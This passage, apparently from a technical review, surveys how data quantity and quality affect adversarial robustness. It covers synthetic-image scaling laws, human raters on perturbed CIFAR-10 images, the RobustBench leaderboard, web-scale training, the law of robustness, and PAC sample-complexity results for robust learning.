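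Later work on standard accuracy has looked for images that are informative as well as realistic. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) observes that larger generated sets bring diminishing returns because many of the images are redundant or too easy. Generating a large pool and discarding most of it wastes computation, so the paper tries to generate informative examples directly. *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (2025) generates new versions only of the training images that a network is slow to learn. Earlier methods typically needed generated sets 10 to 30 times the size of the original dataset. The paper also found that a lower FID did not necessarily improve accuracy, since images too similar to the originals can reinforce the noise in them. It is uncertain whether the same selection rules would improve robust accuracy, because an image that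 is hard for an ordinary classifier may be close to the boundary between two classes, and a small network may lack the capacity to classify it consistently under small perturbations.

More direct evidence comes from language models, where the adversary writes prompts to elicit harmful answers. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) used a generative model to write 1,000 such prompts for each harmful behaviour and trained on only 16 of them. Robustness was 78% with the 16 prompts most likely to elicit the harmful answer and 39% with the 16 least likely. Training on just one of the most likely prompts per behaviour gave 46%, which is still higher than training on the 16 least likely.

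## Scaling laws for robust accuracy and the comparison with people

By 2023, adding more generated images was bringing smaller and smaller gains in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. It was unclear whether the main limit was the number of images, their quality or the size of the network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied all three and fitted a scaling law to the results. A scaling law is a formula used to predict, before training, how well a larger network or dataset would do.

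### The fitted law

Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight wide residual networks, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million generated images. They used three generative models, run with different numbers of steps, to produce images at seven levels of quality, with FIDs between 1.65 and 35.54 (lower means closer to real images). With minor exceptions, they trained on each image only once, so a larger dataset meant more distinct images. For each network, they measured the TRADES loss on the CIFAR-10 test images after a 40-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255.

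Write $N$ for the number of weights, $D$ for the number of training images and $q$ for their FID. With the fitted constants, the main version of the law is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+q)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+q)^{0.16}.$$

The first term of the loss shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third would remain even if both were infinite. Worse images raise the third term and lower the second, so adding more of them reduces the loss by less. Bartoldson and colleagues converted the loss $L$ to robust accuracy using the straight line $1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$, which they fitted to the results of their trained networks.

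The study's best network has 366 million weights and trained on 500 million examples, including repeats and some real images. The generated images had an FID of 1.65, so the formula's three terms are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56, which gives a predicted robust accuracy of 73.6%. The measured accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71%. AutoAttack usually gives accuracies about one point lower than the PGD attack the formula is based on, so the prediction was about a point too low.

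The same formula shows what removing each limit would achieve:

| Change to the best network | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.6% |
| Infinitely large network | 78.1% |
| Infinitely many images of the same quality | 79.3% |
| Both | 83.7% |
| Both, with an FID of zero | 89.8% |

Progress towards these limits is slow because the exponents are small. Halving the first term takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of images, so halving both terms takes more than 350 times the computation and raises the predicted robust accuracy by only five points, to 78.7%.

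Under the law, when the images are good, the network and the dataset should grow at nearly the same rate. With ten times the computation, the network should have about three times as many weights and train on about three times as many images. By this standard, the 2023 record network, with 267 million weights and 70.69% robust accuracy, was too large for its dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million weights on more images, and reached 71.59%. Another of their networks reached 71.7% after training on 300 million generated images and no real ones, although the generators had been trained on CIFAR-10.

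### The predicted ceiling and its cost

Bartoldson and colleagues treat an FID of zero as equivalent to an unlimited supply of CIFAR-10 images. Even then, they predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. They put human performance at about 90% too, and estimate that reaching it would take roughly $10^{30}$ floating-point operations (FLOPs, or individual arithmetic steps). That is about 700 million times the computation used for their best network, and would take 25,000 H100 processors about 3,000 years.

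Adversarial training accounts for part of the high computation, since each training step in the study requires about nine times as much as an ordinary one.

The slow growth is better established than the ceiling. The main version of the law accurately predicted the losses for two image sources that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit. But the ceiling lies far beyond their data. The formula gives a loss of about 0.73 for the largest network and dataset in the fit, and the ceiling corresponds to 0.48. The ceiling estimate also assumes that the line converting losses into accuracies holds between those two values.

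The ceiling also depends on the form of the scaling law. Bartoldson and colleagues tried three forms. The simplest is a power law without a constant term, so it predicts no ceiling. For images with an FID of 1.76 and $10^{25}$ FLOPs, about 7,000 times the computation of their best run, the three forms predict losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63. Bartoldson and colleagues describe these results as similar, but the conversion line translates the losses to robust accuracies of about 88%, 80% and 79%. The two forms with a constant term put the ceiling for perfect images at about 90% and 87%.

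The analysis also assumes that an FID of zero is equivalent to unlimited real data. A generator that only copied its training images would have an FID close to zero without producing anything new. Bartoldson and colleagues studied only one dataset and one family of networks, and they recommend repeating the analysis with others.

### People and the perturbed images

The usual definition of robust accuracy assumes that a perturbation within the budget never changes what a picture shows. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 perturbed test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research group assigned each image to a CIFAR-10 class and marked their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the unperturbed versions. GPT-4 also classified the perturbed images.

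On average, the three people got about 64% of the perturbed images right, and their accuracy was 25% lower than on the clean versions. GPT-4 got 44% right. Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 perturbed images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted a perturbed image as valid if at least two of the four raters (three people and GPT-4) named the correct class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. For example, one perturbed picture of a horse looks like a dog. The other invalid images don't clearly show anything. A budget of 8/255 is therefore large enough to change the apparent class of some pictures, at least when the attack targets a robust network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier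 evidence that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary networks.

So 100% is the wrong target for this benchmark. If all 727 images are invalid, a classifier that agreed with people on everything else would score about 93%. Leaving these images out raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. The network is about 17 points behind people either way, so the invalid images explain almost none of that gap.

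The figure of 90.46% is probably too high as an estimate of human robust accuracy. It comes from three people who knew the dataset well, and it assumes that they would have made no mistakes on the images they didn't classify. The attack also searched for perturbations that fool the network, and an attack aimed at people might have lowered their accuracy further. On the other hand, the 32-by-32 images are hard to recognise even when unaltered. Perturbation accounts for only about six of the ten points that people lost, and they would have made the other errors on the clean images too. The close match between the human estimate and the predicted ceiling of 90% may therefore be partly a coincidence.

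### The leaderboard in 2026

In May 2026, the list of downloadable RobustBench models that Croce and colleagues maintain still had the 2024 network of Bartoldson and colleagues in first place for CIFAR-10. The newest entries in the list come from papers published in 2024. These are the leaders for the ℓ∞ threat model:

| Dataset and budget | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
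| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 20.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 32.6 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 18.9 points |

AutoAttack succeeds on about a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images that the leading network classifies correctly without an attack. The proportion is about a quarter for ImageNet and over two fifths for CIFAR-100. In percentage points, the gap between clean and robust accuracy is smaller on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, partly because the attacker's perturbation budget is half as large.

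The gap between standard and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has narrowed from 30.2 points, for the network that Carmon and colleagues trained with unlabelled Tiny Images in 2019, to 22.6 points for the 2023 record network. Standard accuracy has less room to improve, because the leading network is only about one point behind the ordinarily trained network in the same list.

The list leaves out some stronger ImageNet results. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) scaled up both the network and the number of generated images, and reported 71.54% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack. At the leaderboard's usual perturbation budget, that would be about 12 points above the top listed entry. They also found that the loss oscillated during training, which led to adversarial overfitting, so they changed the training procedure to reduce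 it.

### Training on web images

Another way to enlarge the dataset is to collect far more real images. AdvXL, a method from 2024, reduced the computation needed for adversarial training enough to use very large networks and web collections. Its developers trained ViT-g, a vision transformer, on DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.4 billion web images. This raised the record for ℓ∞ robust accuracy on ImageNet by 11.4 points, from just under 60% to about 71%, close to what Wu and colleagues later achieved with generated images. The network had grown as well as the dataset, so the gain can't be credited to the images alone.

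Unlike the unlabelled images in the 2019 experiments, every image in DataComp-1B comes with a caption, usually text that someone wrote for the web page where the image appeared. Captions cost researchers much less than class labels because they already exist, but they still describe the pictures. AdvXL is therefore evidence that robust training can work without hand-assigned classes for most of its images, but not that it can work without any human description.

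Later work on vision-language models also relies on text. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a version of CLIP adversarially from scratch on web images and captions, then used adversarial training again when teaching a language model to answer questions about pictures. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) starts from an existing CLIP but replaces the usual labelled classes with web images and their texts, and trains the network to match each perturbed image with its text. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* argues that training without text is not ideal, because practical attacks on these models use text to choose the perturbation.

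*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tests several image encoders inside models that answer questions about pictures. On one benchmark with a perturbation budget of 4/255, the score was 28.4 with the original CLIP encoder, 40.9 with FARE, which uses only images, and between 51.0 and 57.8 with three AdvXL encoders. The smallest AdvXL encoder did best, so encoder size alone does not explain AdvXL's advantage over FARE. AdvXL used captions and many more images, and the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

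A larger training set also seems to help much less than a larger network when the networks are not trained against a worst-case adversary. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 networks whose training sets range from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The success rate of its attacks falls with the logarithm of the number of weights. These attacks use random perturbations, masks and image corruptions, which are much weaker tests than AutoAttack, so the results are not comparable with AutoAttack accuracies.

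### The law of robustness

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) suggest that the shortfall may instead arise because networks are too small. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input, measured in ℓ2 distance. If this constant is small, a small perturbation can't change the function's output much.

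Suppose that a function has $p$ adjustable parameters and fits $n$ training examples with $d$ coordinates each. The labels contain some randomness, and the function fits them better than this noise should allow, so it has partly memorised the noise. Apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for the quality of the fit, Bubeck and Sellke prove that, with high probability,

$$\text{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

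About $n$ parameters are generally enough to fit $n$ examples, but a smooth fit needs about $nd$, where $d$ is the number of values in each example. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 images with 3,072 values each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. Ignoring other factors, a function with 1.5 million parameters would have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 10.

The proof starts with a single smooth function, fixed before the data are drawn, and random labels of +1 or −1. It assumes isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions, under which a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. For a function with Lipschitz constant $L$, at least one of the outputs +1 and −1 therefore has a probability of at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$, so the function's chance of fitting all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. With $M$ candidate functions, the chance that any of them fits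 is at most $M$ times as large. A family with $p$ parameters behaves like a finite set in which $\log M$ is roughly $p$, so a fit is very unlikely unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

The bound is close to the best possible. On typical high-dimensional data, a sum of smooth bumps, one of the right height at each training input, fits every label with a Lipschitz constant of order 1 and takes $n(d+1)$ parameters. However, such a function may be useless on new inputs. The law shows that small models can't fit noisy data smoothly, but it doesn't guarantee that large models will be robust on test images.

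Bubeck and Sellke also make an estimate for real data, which they call highly speculative. Images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so they replace $d$ with a smaller effective dimension. The estimate for MNIST is 1 to 10 million parameters, compared with the 0.2 to 3 million at which robust networks had begun to work well. The estimate for ImageNet is 10 to 100 billion, while the robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. They suggest that good robust models for ImageNet might not exist yet because networks are too small. AdvXL later reached about 71% robust accuracy with ViT-g, which has around a billion parameters, so robust accuracy rose a long way without networks of the estimated size.

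Several steps separate the theorem from these experiments:

- The theorem covers ℓ2 smoothness, and most of the experiments use ℓ∞ attacks. Bubeck and Sellke believe that a similar law holds for ℓ∞.
- It applies only if the labels are noisy and the model fits them below the noise level. Early stopping could avoid this, and Bubeck and Sellke cite the experiments of Rice and colleagues as support.
- It relates training error to smoothness everywhere, whereas robust accuracy concerns small balls around test images. Bubeck and Sellke describe the relationship between these quantities as an open problem.

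They also assume that the parameters are not extremely large, and show that the law can fail for three-layer networks without this assumption. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) studies the two-layer case, which they left open. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) goes beyond the isoperimetry condition on the data, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers, among other cases, functions with several outputs and dependent training examples.

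On CIFAR-10, network size does not seem to be the main obstacle to robust accuracy. The 2018 network of Schmidt and colleagues was already large enough to be robust on every training image, and Bartoldson and colleagues beat the 2023 record with a much smaller network. But a network does have to grow to benefit from more images.

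## Whether every learning problem has the gap

Schmidt and colleagues proved their result for Gaussian data and left open what happens when the data can follow any distribution. Learning theorists study this case by fixing a family of classifiers and asking how many examples are enough under any distribution. In 2019, the best known bound for robust learning was exponentially larger than the bound for standard learning. Two papers from August and September 2026 report eliminating this gap.

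### Guarantees for any distribution

The usual framework is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. The learner is given a family of classifiers but not the distribution of the data. From $n$ labelled examples, it must output a classifier with error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. (Here ε is the allowed error, not the adversary's budget.) In the realizable case, some classifier in the family makes no errors. In the agnostic case there may be no such classifier, and the learner only has to come within ε of the lowest error in the family.

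The number of examples depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the family, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. Suppose the inputs are numbers and each classifier labels every number at or above some threshold positive and the rest negative. A single input can get either label, but no threshold makes the smaller of two inputs positive and the larger negative, so the VC dimension is 1. In the realizable case, standard learning needs on the order of $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ examples for the worst distribution. A learner that picks any classifier in the family that fits all the training examples needs close to this number.

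In robust learning, the adversary can turn an input $x$ into any member of a set $U(x)$. This set may be an ℓ∞ ball, but the theorems allow any set. The problem is robustly realizable if some classifier in the family has zero robust error. The obvious learning rule, robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), picks the classifier with the lowest robust error on the training set. Adversarial training approximates RERM.

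### A family on which RERM fails

In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved that RERM can fail even when the VC dimension is 1. A small version of their construction has three inputs, A, B and C, whose perturbation sets don't overlap, and three classifiers. Each classifier labels every point positive except one, its weak point. The first classifier's weak point is in A's perturbation set, the second's is in B's and the third's is in C's, but none is A, B or C itself. The VC dimension is 1 because a negative label at a weak point identifies the classifier and therefore determines all its other labels.

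Suppose that only two of the three inputs occur in the data, equally often, and that both are positive. Standard learning needs no examples, since every classifier labels both inputs correctly. The only robust classifier is the one whose weak point belongs to the input that never occurs. A learner that has seen only A can rule out the first classifier but has to guess between the other two. A wrong guess gives a robust error of 50%, so the expected robust error is 25%.

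Montasser and colleagues scale this up to $3m$ inputs and classifiers with $m$ weak points each. After $m$ examples, any learner that has to choose from the family has an expected robust error of at least 25% on some distribution. They then combine these families, one for each $m$, into a single family that still has VC dimension 1 but that no such learner can learn robustly from any number of examples.

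RERM fails here because it is a proper learner, meaning that it must choose a classifier from the family. No two of the three classifiers share a weak point, so their majority vote answers "positive" everywhere and has zero robust error. But the vote is outside the family, and only an improper learner can output such a classifier. Montasser and colleagues suggest that this limit on proper learners might help to explain why adversarially trained networks generalise badly, but they leave open whether any realistic family of neural networks behaves this way.

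### The exponential bound of 2019

Improper learning always works if the VC dimension is finite. The learner of Montasser and colleagues is based on boosting, which trains a sequence of classifiers and gives more weight to whatever the earlier ones got wrong:

1. Add every allowed perturbation of every training input to the training set, with the original label. Perturbations that all the candidate classifiers treat alike count as one, which keeps the set finite.
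2. Run RERM on a small subset of the original examples, of a size proportional to $d$, chosen so that the resulting classifier is right on at least two thirds of the enlarged set.
3. Increase the weight of the perturbed inputs it got wrong, and repeat.
4. Combine the classifiers by majority vote.

The final vote is correct on every perturbation of every training example. It also generalises, because a small number $k$ of the $n$ training examples determines it completely. Such a classifier is unlikely to get the other $n-k$ examples right under every perturbation if its robust error is high. With probability at least 1 − δ, its robust error is at most $(k\ln n + \ln(1/\delta))/(n-k)$.

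In their proof, $k$ is of order $d\,d^*$, where $d^*$ is the dual VC dimension. The dual dimension swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers whose answers can form every possible pattern as the input varies. For thresholds, $d^*$ is 1, because no input is both above the higher of two thresholds and below the lower one. For linear classifiers, $d^*$ is of the same order as $d$. In the worst case it is $2^{d+1}-1$, which is 2,047 for $d = 10$ and about two million for $d = 20$, so the bound on the number of examples is exponential in $d$ for some families. The computation is also prohibitive, since the learner calls RERM on the order of $n^d$ times.

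A finite VC dimension is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary. Montasser and colleagues give the extreme case of an adversary who can turn any input into any other. Only the two classifiers that give every input the same label are then worth considering. If one of them is perfect, a single labelled example identifies it, even if the family contains every possible classifier and has infinite VC dimension.

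### Two dimensions for robust learning

That example suggests counting only labellings that stay the same when the adversary perturbs the inputs. The dimension $\mathrm{VC}_U$ is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way while giving all perturbations of each input the same label. Suppose the inputs are the numbers 1 to 10, the family contains every possible labelling, and the adversary can move an input by one step. The VC dimension is 10. Inputs one or two steps apart have overlapping perturbation sets, so the family can't give those sets different constant labels. The perturbation sets of 1, 4, 7 and 10 don't overlap, and no larger set of inputs has this property, so $\mathrm{VC}_U$ is 4.

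Robust learning always needs at least order $\mathrm{VC}_U/\varepsilon$ labelled examples, and sometimes many more. Suppose there are three positions in a row, left, middle and right, and the adversary can move an input by one step. The family has two classifiers, which both label the left positive and the right negative but disagree about the middle. $\mathrm{VC}_U$ is zero because neither classifier is negative throughout the left position's perturbation set, neither is positive throughout the right position's, and both assign mixed labels within the middle position's.

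Suppose $n$ such triples sit side by side, far enough apart that the adversary can't move an input from one to another, and the family contains a classifier for every combination of middle labels. Suppose also that each triple produces only left inputs or only right inputs. A robust classifier must label the middle positive if the triple produces left inputs and negative if it produces right inputs. A learner that has never seen an input from a triple can only guess its middle label. With 1,000 equally common triples, a learner needs about 3,900 examples on average to reach a robust error of 1%, although $\mathrm{VC}_U$ is still zero.

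The robust shattering dimension, $\mathrm{RS}_U$, captures this difficulty. It is the size of the largest robustly shattered set. A set of points $x_1,\dots,x_k$ is robustly shattered if each $x_i$ lies in the perturbation sets of two inputs, $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$, and if, for every way of labelling the points, some classifier in the family is positive on all of $U(z_i^+)$ whenever $x_i$ is labelled positive and negative on all of $U(z_i^-)$ whenever $x_i$ is labelled negative. In the triples, the middle points are robustly shattered, with the left inputs as $z_i^+$ and the right inputs as $z_i^-$, so $\mathrm{RS}_U = n$. Montasser and colleagues proved that supervised robust learning needs at least order $\mathrm{RS}_U/\varepsilon$ examples. In general $\mathrm{VC}_U \le \mathrm{RS}_U \le d$, and both gaps can be infinite.

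### Which of the examples need labels

In the triples, the learner doesn't need any labels because it knows in advance that left inputs are positive and right inputs are negative. It doesn't know which inputs occur, but it can learn this from unlabelled inputs. *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, 2022) shows that this separation holds for every family.

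In the simplest case, the learner knows exactly which inputs can occur. It can discard every classifier whose answer changes within the perturbation set of a possible input, because such a classifier can't be the perfect one. The remaining family has VC dimension at most $\mathrm{VC}_U$. Standard learning within that family therefore takes order $(\mathrm{VC}_U+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ labels, and no method can do better in the worst case.

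When the learner has only a sample of unlabelled inputs, Attias and colleagues use a two-step algorithm that resembles robust self-training. The first step trains a classifier $h_1$ on the labelled examples for standard accuracy only. It treats each classifier in the family as undefined at any input where the classifier's prediction changes within the perturbation set, and counts "undefined" as a mistake. This reduces the VC dimension from $d$ to $\mathrm{VC}_U$ and doesn't affect the perfect classifier, whose prediction never changes within the perturbation set of an input that occurs. The second step uses $h_1$ to label the unlabelled inputs, then passes them to a supervised robust learner that tolerates some wrong labels.

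Suppose the target is a robust error of 3%. The first step brings the standard error of $h_1$ down to 1%. The perfect classifier then disagrees with 1% of the pseudo-labels, so its robust error against them is 1%. The second step finds a classifier whose robust error against the pseudo-labels is at most one percentage point higher, or 2%. Since 1% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, this classifier's robust error against the true labels is at most 3%.

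In the robustly realizable case, this needs on the order of $\mathrm{VC}_U/\varepsilon$ labels, up to logarithmic factors, and as many unlabelled inputs as a supervised robust learner would need labelled ones. The total amount of data doesn't shrink, but the reduction in labels can be arbitrarily large, as it is for the triples. Attias and colleagues point out that standard PAC learning has no comparable reduction.

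Linear classifiers give a less artificial example. If inputs have length at most 1 and the ℓ2 budget is γ, $\mathrm{VC}_U$ is about $1/\gamma^2$, whereas the VC dimension is one more than the number of coordinates. With 3,072 coordinates and a budget of 0.1, $\mathrm{VC}_U$ is about 100 and the VC dimension is 3,073. If a robust classifier exists, the smaller number also determines how many labels are needed for standard accuracy, because the first step of the algorithm already achieves standard accuracy.

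### When no classifier is perfectly robust

The guarantee becomes much weaker if even the best classifier in the family has a robust error of η > 0. With order $\mathrm{VC}_U/\varepsilon^2$ labels, again ignoring logarithmic factors, the algorithm then reaches a robust error of $3\eta+\varepsilon$. The factor of three arises because the pseudo-labels are wrong on a share η of the inputs, the best classifier fails on another share η, and the wrong pseudo-labels count again when the result is compared with the true labels. For two classes, always predicting the more common class has a robust error of at most 50%, so the guarantee is informative only when η is below about 17%.

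A learner needs at least order $\mathrm{RS}_U/\varepsilon^2$ labels to reach $\eta+\varepsilon$, even if it knows the input distribution exactly. This is the same lower bound as in supervised learning. The triples again show why. Suppose left and right inputs are equally common in every triple, and some of their labels are wrong. Whatever a classifier in the family answers in the middle, the adversary can defeat it on one side. The learner does better to protect the side with fewer wrong labels, and it can only find out which side that is from labels.

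Attias and colleagues also show that with order $\mathrm{VC}_U$ labels, no method can guarantee an error much below $1.5\eta+\varepsilon$. They leave open which factor between 1.5 and 3 is best possible. As far as anyone knows, image classifiers are in the agnostic case, since the leading CIFAR-10 network still has a robust error of about 26%. The strongest theorem about replacing labels therefore doesn't apply to them directly.

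### The linear bound of 2026

Before 2026, researchers had avoided the exponential bound by changing the problem. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, gave the learner the unlabelled test inputs in advance, possibly already perturbed. The learner's robust error was linear in the VC dimension, but they compared it with a more restrictive notion of the best possible error. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, compared the learner with the classifier that does best against a slightly stronger adversary. For perturbation balls, the number of examples needed in this relaxed setting still grew with the number of coordinates.

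Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proves a linear bound for the original problem. In the robustly realizable case, on the order of

$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples are enough, whatever the family, the distribution and the perturbation sets. The learner is simple. It draws many random samples from the training set, with replacement, runs RERM on each, and outputs the majority vote of the resulting classifiers. This is bagging, a technique from the 1990s, with RERM in place of ordinary training. (In detail, each sample comes from a randomly chosen initial portion of the training set, which helps to make the guarantee hold with high probability.)

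The proof first considers an adversary who must choose one perturbation for each possible input before seeing the training data. Against this adversary, robust learning is standard learning with each input replaced by its chosen perturbation. The VC dimension is still at most $d$, and RERM correctly classifies the chosen perturbation of every training input. A standard theorem then implies that classifiers trained on $n$ random examples have an average error rate of order $d/n$.

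This holds for any perturbations chosen in advance, including the most damaging ones. For each input $x$, let the adversary choose the perturbation that fools the largest share, $a(x)$, of the classifiers that RERM might produce from random training sets. The proof uses a slightly stronger theorem to show that the average of $a(x)^2$ is at most $c\,d/n$ for some constant $c$. A majority vote of these classifiers can fail only where $a(x)$ is at least one half, so its robust error is at most $4c\,d/n$.

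A single RERM classifier has no such guarantee, because the adversary can look for that classifier's weak points. The adversary can defeat a vote only with a perturbation that fools half the classifiers at once. In the family with inputs A, B and C, every classifier has a weak point, but no perturbation fools two of the three.

In practice, the learner has one training set of $n$ examples, not many independent ones. The second part of the proof therefore treats a training example as if it were new. A random sample of $n-1$ draws with replacement misses any given example with probability at least $1/e$, or about 37%. Classifiers that trained on the example are robustly correct on it, so only those that missed it make mistakes. The error rate among those that missed it is therefore at most $e \approx 2.7$ times the rate among all the classifiers, and that overall rate is already small for most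 examples. An example that the voting classifiers have never seen is no different from a new one, so the vote also works on new data.

The last part makes the vote practical by replacing the $n^n$ possible samples with a random selection of order $d^*+\log(1/\delta)$ of them, which gives nearly the same vote at every input. The dual dimension, which made the 2019 bound exponential, now affects only the number of times the learner runs RERM.

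### How many runs of RERM are necessary

Montasser also proves that this number can't be reduced in general. There are families with $d^* = 2^{d+1}-1$ on which any learner that calls RERM fewer than $d^*$ times has robust error above 20% with probability at least one third, however many examples it has. The theorem assumes that the learner knows the family only through the classifiers that RERM returns.

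For $d = 1$, where $d^* = 3$, the idea fits in a small table. Suppose the learner has made two calls and received two classifiers, neither of them the perfect one. The construction contains two inputs with opposite labels to which these classifiers respond as follows:

| Classifier | Answer on the positive input | Answer on the negative input |
|---|---|---|
| First returned | Negative | Negative |
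| Second returned | Positive | Positive |
| Every other classifier in the family | Positive | Negative |

Neither returned classifier distinguishes the two inputs, so no combination of these classifiers can identify the positive input. A third classifier would identify it. In the full proof, the family is so large that even a huge training set leaves many candidates for the perfect classifier, and RERM is unlikely to return the right one. The adversary can also move many test inputs to a pair that the returned classifiers don't distinguish, which makes the robust error large.

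Standard learning has no such requirement. Larsen proved in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (2022) that bagging is also optimal for standard learning, and later work that Montasser cites reduced the number of training runs to three. But the exponential number of runs is a worst case. For linear classifiers, $d^*$ equals $d$, and for some networks it is polynomial in $d$.

Montasser's bound still had extra logarithmic factors in the agnostic case. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (September 2026) removes them with a variant called binomial bagging, in which each voter trains on a random subset that includes each example with probability one half. Robust learning then needs on the order of $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ examples in the realizable case and $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ in the agnostic case. Both bounds match those for standard learning up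 to constant factors. The two papers are recent, so their proofs have probably had little outside scrutiny.

These bounds also reduce the number of labels that unlabelled data can save. In 2022, even a version of the two-step algorithm that needed order $d$ labels was an exponential improvement on supervised robust learning. Now supervised robust learning also needs only order $d$ labels, so unlabelled inputs save many labels only where $\mathrm{VC}_U$ is much smaller than the supervised requirement. Using the new learners as the algorithm's second step also reduces the number of unlabelled inputs it needs from order $d\,d^*$ to roughly order $d$ for a fixed target error.

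The exact amount of data needed for a particular family and a particular adversary is still unknown. The VC dimension gives an upper limit that holds for every adversary, but some adversaries make the problem much easier, such as one who can turn any input into any other. The September paper leaves open a 2022 conjecture about the right measure.

### Why the Gaussian gap remains

The 2026 theorems are consistent with the 2018 Gaussian proof. That proof compares robust and standard learning on the same distribution, while the theorems compare the worst distribution for robust learning with the worst distribution for standard learning, and these can be different distributions.

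In the Gaussian example with a million coordinates, one labelled example gave 87% standard accuracy and 64 gave 97% robust accuracy. Linear classifiers with a million coordinates have a VC dimension of about a million, so the worst-case bounds for both kinds of learning are about a million examples or more. Robust learning in the Gaussian model is therefore far easier than in the worst case, and the gap appears because standard learning is easier still. The triples show an even larger gap on a single distribution, since standard accuracy needs no examples and robust accuracy needs a number that grows with the number of triples.

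Robust learning may need far more data than standard learning on a given distribution, even though it needs no more when the comparison is over all distributions together. The first comparison matters more to people who train image classifiers, because they face one distribution at a time.

The worst-case theorems also don't predict how many images a network needs. A network with 36 million weights typically has a VC dimension of at least that order, far more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, so the bounds give no guarantee for standard or robust accuracy. The constants are also large. A single step of Montasser's proof contributes a factor of 448.

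The theorems may still help in designing methods. They suggest that a vote among several adversarially trained networks could generalise better than any one of them, and the September paper raises the question of whether a bagging-based approach could reduce robust overfitting. In pre-training experiments by Chen, Liu and colleagues, averaging the predictions of three networks gave higher robust accuracy than any single network, which is slight evidence that voting helps. But those networks were pre-trained on different tasks and did not train on resampled data, so the experiment doesn't test the theorems.

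### When more data lowers standard accuracy

More data can also help or harm a robust model's accuracy on unmodified inputs. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models*, studied Gaussian and Bernoulli models under ℓ∞ attacks. They proved that more training data can widen the difference between robust and ordinary models' error on unmodified inputs, and worked out when the difference starts to narrow again.

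A simple linear learner shows how this can happen. It averages the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, and gives each coordinate a weight of +1, −1 or 0. The ordinary version uses the sign of each coordinate's average as its weight. The robust version does the same, except that it gives a coordinate zero weight if its average is smaller in magnitude than the adversary's budget, because the adversary could then take away more than the coordinate contributes.

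Suppose there are 100 coordinates, each with a class centre of 1, noise of standard deviation 1 and a budget of 1.5. After one example, noise pushes about 31 of the averages above 1.5. The robust learner uses those coordinates, and they are enough to classify unmodified inputs with nearly 100% accuracy. After 25 examples, the averages are close to their true value of 1, so the learner usually keeps one coordinate or none, and its accuracy on unmodified inputs falls to about two thirds on average. The ordinary learner keeps improving as examples are added.

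In this example, the budget is larger than the signal in every coordinate, so no robust classifier exists and the robust learner is right to give up. The effect matters more when some coordinates also have strong signals. With enough data, the robust learner then keeps the strong coordinates and drops the weak ones, which would still have helped on unmodified inputs. The training objective causes this loss of accuracy, and more data of any kind only brings the learner closer to optimizing that objective.

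Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, distinguish three regimes for Gaussian data and a linear loss. With a weak adversary, more data improves standard accuracy. With a medium one, the error falls, rises and falls again as the training set grows. With a strong one, more data reduces standard accuracy almost from the start.

### Unlabelled data as a repair

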